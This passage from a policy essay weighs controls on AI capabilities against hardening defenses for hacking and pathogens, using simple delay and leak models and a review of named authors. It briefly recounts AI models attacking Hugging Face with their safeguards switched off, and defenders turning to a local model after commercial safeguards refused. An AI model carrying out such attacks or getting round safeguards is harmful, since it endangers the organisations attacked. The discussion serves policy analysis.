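So far the control has been permanent. A control on a fixed capability will probably only delay it, so its value depends on what changes in the meantime. Let B be the length of the adaptation buffer, in years from the first warning until attackers get the capability. Suppose that defenders start work at the warning and reduce the rate of successful attacks by a constant proportion, k, each year. Attackers who had the capability t years after the warning would succeed L × exp(−kt) times a year. They get it after B years, so the expected number of attacks from then on is the integral of that rate from B onwards:

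total = L × exp(−kB) / k.

If the rate halves every year, k is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Adding six months of buffer then leaves 71% of the later harm, and adding twelve leaves 50%, whether the buffer was originally a month or two years. At that pace, the measured open-weight lags of four and seven months would leave 79% and 67% of the harm that immediate publication would cause.

Few defenders halve their losses in exactly a year, so the next table compares defenses of different speeds, with L = 3 and starting from no buffer.

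| Time for defenses to halve the attack rate | Total attacks with no delay | With six months' delay | With twelve months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.1 | 0.3 (25%) | 0.1 (6%) |
| One year | 4.3 | 3.1 (71%) | 2.2 (50%) |
| Five years | 21.6 | 20.2 (93%) | 18.8 (87%) |

A twelve-month delay prevents about one attack in the first row, two in the second and almost three in the last. Slow defenders therefore avoid the most attacks, although fast defenders see the largest percentage reduction. Fast defenders would soon have been safe anyway, so they had fewer attacks to avoid. In this model a delay prevents exactly the attacks that would have happened during it, so it can never prevent more than L times the length of the delay.

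If defenses do not improve, k is zero and the delay only postpones the attacks. A water company that patches nothing gets one year without attacks and then faces three a year, as it would have without the delay. The delay still benefits people who would have been hurt in that first year, and the total number of attacks by any later date is three lower. But the company is no safer afterward, and it would need another delay to get another year without attacks.

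The formula also assumes that the defenders' progress doesn't depend on the control, which could be wrong in two ways. If officials act only after the first successful attack, defenses start improving only when the control fails, and the total harm is L/k however long the buffer was. Someone who expects governments to waste the time can therefore reasonably value the delay at little more than the months without attacks. But if a restricted model helps defenders find flaws before attackers have it, as it did for Project Glasswing's participants, k is higher during the buffer and the delay prevents more harm than the formula suggests.

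Attackers may improve too. If defenses halve the success rate each year while the number of capable attackers doubles, the two cancel and k is effectively zero. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would end the buffer early, and controls on new models could not restore it.

Some defenses arrive all at once instead of improving steadily. Esvelt treats delay as a way to gain time for three large projects. The first is a network that would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater to catch any spreading pathogen early. He estimates that covering every American port of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. The second is protective masks for the roughly one in ten Americans whose work keeps food, water, power, policing and health care going. The third is lights that kill germs in the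 air of public buildings.

He doesn't think vaccines alone would be enough. Governments have aimed to produce a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant of the Covid virus had infected about a quarter of Americans 100 days after it was sequenced. If most of the protection comes only when a project is finished, each month of delay until then prevents the same number of attacks, and further delay prevents few.

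Controls may be needed for many years. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, describes a 2025 RAND study in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Esvelt doubts that adequate defenses will be available to all of humanity even in the medium term. Delaying AI help with pathogens by a few months is therefore unlikely to outlast the danger, though each month of delay still helps.

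A real control leaks during the buffer as well. If a fraction q of the attacks gets through before the end of the buffer and all of them do afterwards, the share of the total harm that remains is

1 − (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−kB)).

If q = 0.3, the buffer lasts one year and defenses halve the rate every year, expected harm is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, of what it would be without the control. A perfect one-year control would reduce it to 50%, and a leaky two-year control would reduce it to 47.5%. In this example, adding a second year reduces expected harm slightly more than stopping every leak in the first.

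### The leak fraction at which a control stops paying

A control also has a yearly cost, C, which includes the useful work it prevents as well as the cost of enforcement. It prevents (1 − q) × L × H of harm a year, so it is worth having, compared with doing nothing, as long as q is below

1 − C / (L × H).

With L = 3, harm of $2 billion per attack and a cost of $1 billion a year, the break-even leak fraction is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A control that let through four attacks in five would still pay for itself. If L were 0.1, expected harm would be only $200 million a year, and even a control with no leaks would cost more than it saved. Judging whether a leaky control is worthwhile therefore requires an estimate of the harm it is meant to prevent.

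Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, using an American government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. At that value, a control on AI help with pathogens that cost $10 billion a year would break even if 90% of the added harm still occurred. One that cost $50 billion would break even at 50%. With his reviewers' estimate of 6,000 extra deaths, worth about $53 billion, the first control would break even at 81% and the second at about 5%. The $10 billion control could therefore leak most of the harm and still be worthwhile on either estimate, but the case for the $50 billion control depends on which estimate is right.

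Officials deciding whether to tighten a control should compare the extra cost with the extra harm prevented. In the $2 billion example, reducing the leak fraction from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents $600 million of harm a year. If the inspections needed would cost $900 million, officials should accept the larger leak. The best available control will usually still have leaks, because closing the last ones tends to cost the most.

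The calculation can also show when to end a control. Suppose the leak fraction starts at 30% and cheaper training raises it by 15 percentage points a year. It would reach the 83% break-even after about three and a half years, and from then on the control would cost the government more than it saved. That date would come sooner if enforcement also became more expensive as more developers became able to reach the capability.

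Since the comparison is with doing nothing, a control that passes this test could still be worse than spending the same money on hardening.

### Errors that distort the result

It is easy to assume wrongly that leaks are independent. A leak fraction of 0.3 could mean that each attacker has a 30% chance of getting through, or that there is a 30% chance that somebody publishes the weights and everyone gets through. With L = 3, both give an average of 0.9 attacks a year, but the chance of at least one attack is 59% in the first case and 0.3 × 95%, or about 29%, in the second. The second control usually works but occasionally fails completely, so a government relying on it needs a plan for the year in which it fails.

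Leaks of model weights are mostly of the second kind. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once someone has stripped a model's safeguards, the modified copy can reach a large number of users. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself. It also suggests that misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among actors with the resources to run and modify them. So a single leak can let through many attackers at once, and at first they will mostly be the better-resourced ones.

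Ignoring displacement makes a control look better than it is. If a fraction d of the attackers it stops can find the same help elsewhere, the true leak fraction is

q + (1 − q) × d.

With q = 0.3, the leak fraction is 65% if half of the remaining 70% succeed and 93% if nine-tenths do. The June 2026 order against Fable is probably an extreme case, since according to Anthropic's evidence, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws. In Esvelt's example from biology, companies that had agreed to screen DNA orders supplied an estimated 80% of the market in 2022, but their screening could stop far fewer than 80% of attackers because attackers don't choose suppliers at random.

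Displacement is easy to exaggerate too. Attackers need time and skill to find another supplier and learn to use another model, and some may give up. Someone who cites displacement as a reason to drop a control should be able to name the alternative that attackers would use.

A single average leak rate for hacking and biology can mislead in either direction. Suppose hackers carry out 30 serious attacks a year, each costing $100 million, and a control lets 80% of them through. Suppose a biological attack costing $1 trillion happens once a century on average, and the control lets 20% of that risk through. The control then leaks about 80% of attacks but only 34% of expected harm, because it prevents $8.6 billion of the $13 billion in damage expected each year. An official who saw only the 80% figure might scrap a control that was preventing two-thirds of the damage.

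The speed of defense also differs. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to reach people. Even "biology" may be too broad a category, as David Manheim, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says that "biorisk is not one thing". A control on chatbots that coach beginners may do nothing about the specialised software that experts use. When Righetti added AI help with discovering new viruses to his scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only from 1.05% to 1.3%. Expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because he assumed that each epidemic would be four times as deadly.

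## Comparing decentralized defense with a realistic baseline

A control on AI can prevent more harm than it costs and still be a worse use of money than hardening. Choosing between them requires comparing how governments and companies would actually run each. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticized economists for pointing out a flaw in how markets pay for research and concluding that the government should step in, without checking whether it would do better. He called this comparison of an existing arrangement with an ideal one the "nirvana approach", and wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other.

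Demsetz linked three fallacies to this approach, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes. "The grass is always greener" assumes that whatever replaces a flawed arrangement must be better, for instance that hardening must work because licences leak. "The free lunch" ignores the replacement's costs, such as the staff needed to patch every hospital's computers. "The people could be different" assumes people will change their habits, as in a plan that needs water companies to act on warnings they have ignored for years. The mistake is easy to make, and Cole's *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) accuses Demsetz of making it himself two years before he described these fallacies, in an article on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

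### The same error in both directions

Hendrycks and colleagues hold hardening to a much higher standard than their own controls. They write that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to find and patch them all. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which never became impermeable. The controls, however, only have to lower the expected number of working smuggled chips. By that standard, hardening should count as a success if it reduces the number of successful break-ins. Ransomware does far less damage to a hospital that can restore its files from backups within a day, even if the hospital hasn't patched every flaw. The missile comparison fits a pandemic virus better, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

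Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make roughly the opposite mistake. They judge the benefits of control by a leaky version that gains a few months at most, but they judge its burdens by a strict version, in which officials approve each model release and perhaps restrict where researchers can move. Strict control would presumably gain more than a few months, and mild control would be much less burdensome. They do recognise that interventions differ, and they place pre-release tests and chip controls towards the mild end. Their case against strict control is strong, but it doesn't apply to pre-release tests.

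### Five baselines

How much hardening is needed depends on the control that exists alongside it. The delays in the table are rough judgements for non-state attackers, based on the lags and training costs described earlier.

| Baseline | Delay before attackers get a new capability | What hardening must still do against cyberattack | What hardening must still do against pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
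| No control | None | Withstand the newest models from the first day | Have screening, masks and clean air ready before the model exists |
| Today's company-run restrictions | Four to seven months, longer for difficult exploits | Patch whatever can be patched in that time, and isolate or back up the rest | Nearly the same, since big projects take years |
| Leaky national licensing | Little more than today while other countries' developers publish | The same, but with guaranteed access for hospitals and incident responders if the licence requires it | The same, with earlier warning from mandatory tests |
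| US-Chinese agreement covering non-state access | Perhaps one to two years | Replace some old systems, and still face state hackers | Finish the larger projects in time, and still face experts and states |
| Verified global halt | Indefinite for new capabilities, none for published ones | Resist models already downloaded, and better software built around them | Stop natural epidemics and attackers who don't need AI |

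Any control looks best when compared with no control at all. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategy with a "hands-off" one, under which nobody has to test models for weapons use and anyone can buy chips. Hardly any leading developer is that hands-off. Even Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A new law should get credit only for what it adds to the restrictions that companies already apply.

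American licensing alone would add little delay, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. But if Washington and Beijing each licensed their own developers for their own reasons, the effect would be close to that of an agreement between them, even without a treaty.

No agreement on non-state access exists. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operating in mid-November, though officials planned talks on managing misuse. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes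 that no written statement included this agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Bessent called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers are already using. That lead does little to protect a hospital that doesn't have the leading model. If Bessent is right about the attacks, he has a reason to ask Beijing about the publication of these models.

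The realistic baseline for planning in December 2026 is therefore company-run restrictions plus a few elements of licensing, such as the EU's power to recall models and China's registration of exports. Defenders should count on months of delay, and treat a year or two as something governments might still achieve.

### What control costs

Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The June order against Anthropic's models had all three. A short waiting period before publication, if Congress enacted it, would have only the first two.

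History supports their emphasis on process. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Through ordinary lawmaking, Congress eventually passed a narrower, more tolerable version that required the offender to have knowingly aided a crime. When a cabinet secretary imposes a control by unpublished letter, nobody has the chance to narrow it this way.

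The longer the control lasts, the more surveillance it requires, as Toner's uranium analogy illustrates. Buterin quotes an extreme thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Toner complains that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer, and asks those who want only a short delay to say so.

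Control also prevents useful work. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 study projecting that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies measure the effect of advanced open-weight models. Most of the 2.2% comes from ordinary software, so limiting only the few most capable models would put a small part of it at risk. Some researchers would lose more. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires access to the weights. Any use where private data can't leave the premises also requires the weights.

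### Defenders locked out: Hugging Face in July 2026

The clearest example of control hurting a defender comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. An attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. After an AI-based alarm system detected the attack, staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 logged events, some of them decoys.

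After the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. The analysis sent none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face didn't yet know that the attacking models were OpenAI's, which OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later.

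Hugging Face says that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it recommends that defenders choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises companies to test their commercial model on real malicious files in advance. Providers could also approve incident responders beforehand, as OpenAI does for selected partners through Daybreak. But companies would have to apply before an attack, and those approved would still be sending stolen credentials to an outsider. Few hospitals have either the approval or a machine that can run GLM-5.2.

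The case is weaker evidence against limits on publishing new models. A limit introduced that month would have left GLM-5.2 on the company's machines. Defenders would be harmed a year or two later, if they had only old models to run while attackers used newer ones. A limit on publication also wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the attacking models were running inside their own developer's test with the safeguards switched off. Uren concludes that the United States shouldn't ban foreign open-weight models outright, though he expects open-weight models to be capable of this kind of attack before long.

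### What hardening costs, and where it fails

AI finds flaws much faster than people can install fixes. In July the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren reports that AI tools probably found them, though nobody has confirmed it. A fix protects a machine only after its operator installs it, and until then attackers can use the disclosure to learn where to look.

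Many defenders haven't taken cheaper precautions either. The same month, a hacker broke into Romania's land registry with valid credentials and, after failing to extort the agency, wiped its systems and backups, which brought the country's property market to a standstill. Offline copies would have limited the damage, but delaying the spread of AI would not have made the agency keep them.

Other defenses are expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes internet-connected thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. Replacing a transformer can take years, so a grid operator would need to keep spares. Kapoor and Narayanan correctly say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but grid operators, schools and DNA suppliers have to pay instead. Under Buterin's idea of making owners liable for equipment that an AI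 hijacks, a hospital would have to pay even if it had no way to fix the flaw.

Hardening involves some surveillance too. Kapoor and Narayanan want to track access to dangerous biological materials, and the pandemic response Buterin imagines would collect air-quality readings from thousands of people, though with cryptography to protect their privacy.

Some threats have no adequate defense. Many viruses have no cure. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "mirror bacteria", organisms with reversed molecular structures that immune systems might not recognise. Masks and air filters might slow the spread between people because they don't rely on the immune system, but they wouldn't protect crops or wildlife. Leading researchers have called for a halt to work on creating such bacteria, which is also control at the source, though of biology, not AI.

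### Does hardening need the infeasibility premise?

Suppose AI-assisted attacks would do 100 units of harm a year with neither policy. Control alone would leave 60 and hardening alone would leave 50. If each removed the same share of harm regardless of the other, the two together would leave 30. Hardening would then prevent 50 units without control and 30 with it. A hardening programme that costs the equivalent of 20 units is worth having in either case, while one that costs 40 is worth having only if control fails. So whether control is feasible affects the decision only for hardening programmes that cost between 30 and 50 units.

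Control also prevents 40 units alone and 20 alongside hardening. Evidence that hardening works therefore doesn't refute the case for a control that costs less than 20 units.

In practice, control and hardening help each other. Suppose control delays attackers long enough for defenders to finish more of their work, so that hardening removes 70% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. Together they leave 18 units of harm, and hardening prevents 42 units with control in place. The infeasibility premise then matters only for hardening measures that cost between 42 and 50 units.

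Much hardening is worthwhile even apart from AI. A network that detects new viruses in wastewater catches natural epidemics, and patched software resists hackers who don't use AI. Bernardi and colleagues add that control blocks good uses along with bad ones, which is a reason to harden whether or not control is feasible. Tse and colleagues go further by making society's resilience a factor in deciding whether to publish a model. Under their framework, a model that is too dangerous to release in a fragile society can be acceptable in a well-defended one. Even a government with perfect control over publication would want to harden, because that would let it end the control sooner.

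The premise is needed only to conclude that society should harden *instead* of controlling access. That conclusion requires showing that every realistic control, even a mild one, would do more harm than it would prevent when added to the hardening that will actually happen.

### The strongest case for each position

**Toner** assumes something like today's restrictions, slightly extended. Her plan's best feature is that it needs no treaty, so local governments, start-ups and established companies can start their own projects immediately. But it depends on developers choosing to leave a gap, and on defenders having enough time to use it. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks making the most of the available time is better than clamping down on access.

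Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that open models trail by a few months. Their strongest point is that defenses spread across thousands of organisations fail in some places but not others, while a control with one chokepoint can fail everywhere on the day somebody publishes a model. This is most convincing for hacking, where one company's failure leaves the others' defenses intact. It is less convincing for a contagious virus, since an outbreak in the worst-prepared city can spread to the best-prepared one.

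Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a rule that doesn't require perfect control. Society should share technology that favours defenders, restrict technology that favours attackers and could cause catastrophe, and debate the cases in between. They reject a voluntary halt because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it. They assume that rival powers can cooperate against terrorists, as the United States did when it helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. That precedent is weaker for published model weights, because Russia didn't want to give its uranium away, whereas Beijing has seen advantages in letting its companies publish. The proposal would require persuading Beijing to regard some publications as leaks.

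**Buterin** makes a political argument that doesn't depend on whether central control is feasible, and he accepts that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far. He argues that when attacking is easier than defending, people look for a protector, who may then never give up power. Hardening makes them less willing to accept one. He assumes that no authority is reliable enough to depend on in normal times, but in an emergency he would accept a "soft pause", which is close to a temporary global halt. It would be run by international bodies of the kind he otherwise distrusts, though his rules on signatures would limit what they could do with that power.

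***Beyond the binary***, from the Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to assuming workable licensing. Its tiered approach would let developers publish more capable models as they demonstrate that the risks are manageable, while governments invest in preparedness. The best argument for this approach is that developers can delay publishing a model but can't withdraw it once it's published. The paper also contains the main objection, which is that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous. The approach therefore protects people only as well as the least careful developer with an equally capable model does, so protection against pathogens requires restraint from both the United States and China.

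### Judging the claim that control is infeasible, so society should harden

These questions test the claim wherever it appears.

1. Whom should the control stop, from doing what, and for how long?
2. Which leak defeats it, and has anyone measured that leak for this capability?
3. Would the leak remain if governments cooperated, or could the speaker's own side close it?
4. What would companies do anyway, without the proposed control?
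5. Do the costs and benefits that the speaker gives for control belong to the same version of it?
6. Which defenders will have finished what, by what date, and with whose money?
7. Does a defense against this threat exist?
8. Would the hardening be worth its cost even with the control in place? If so, its feasibility doesn't matter to the decision to harden.

The International Center for Law & Economics writes that whether adversaries can "ever" obtain computing power matters less than whether deployed systems can be hardened against misuse. It doesn't specify an adversary or a time limit. The implied claim that adversaries will eventually obtain computing power is probably right about China and chips. But it doesn't bear on whether governments could keep a pathogen-capable model from terrorists for two years, because a terrorist would download the model rather than train it.

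On the evidence of December 2026, the answers differ between the two threats. Most of the protection against hacking by criminals has to come from hardening. The delay from company restrictions helps modestly, mainly by benefiting defenders who patch quickly. Against novices making pathogens, the largest defenses take years to build, so a joint American and Chinese limit on publication is worth pursuing in the meantime.

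- An open-weight model matches the best closed ones at exploiting hardened software within a month or two. Restrictions on hacking help would then hardly justify locking out defenders. A lag of more than a year would strengthen the case for them.
- Beijing refuses a licence because terrorists could misuse the model, or the two governments sign a text that covers non-state access. Planners could then count on a longer delay for pathogens.
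- Somebody outside the leading companies trains and publishes a model that coaches novices through making a virus. Money and attention should then move from limits on publication to screening, masks and clean air.
- Hospitals and water companies install fixes no faster during the next restricted release than they did during the last. The delay would then be worth only the attacks that don't happen while it lasts.
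- Providers routinely approve incident responders before an attack, which would lower the cost of safeguards. A second case like Hugging Face's a year from now would suggest that the cost is permanent.
- Cities install air disinfection that works against almost any airborne germ. By the sorting rule of Hendrycks and colleagues, some biological AI tools that now call for restriction might then be safe to share.
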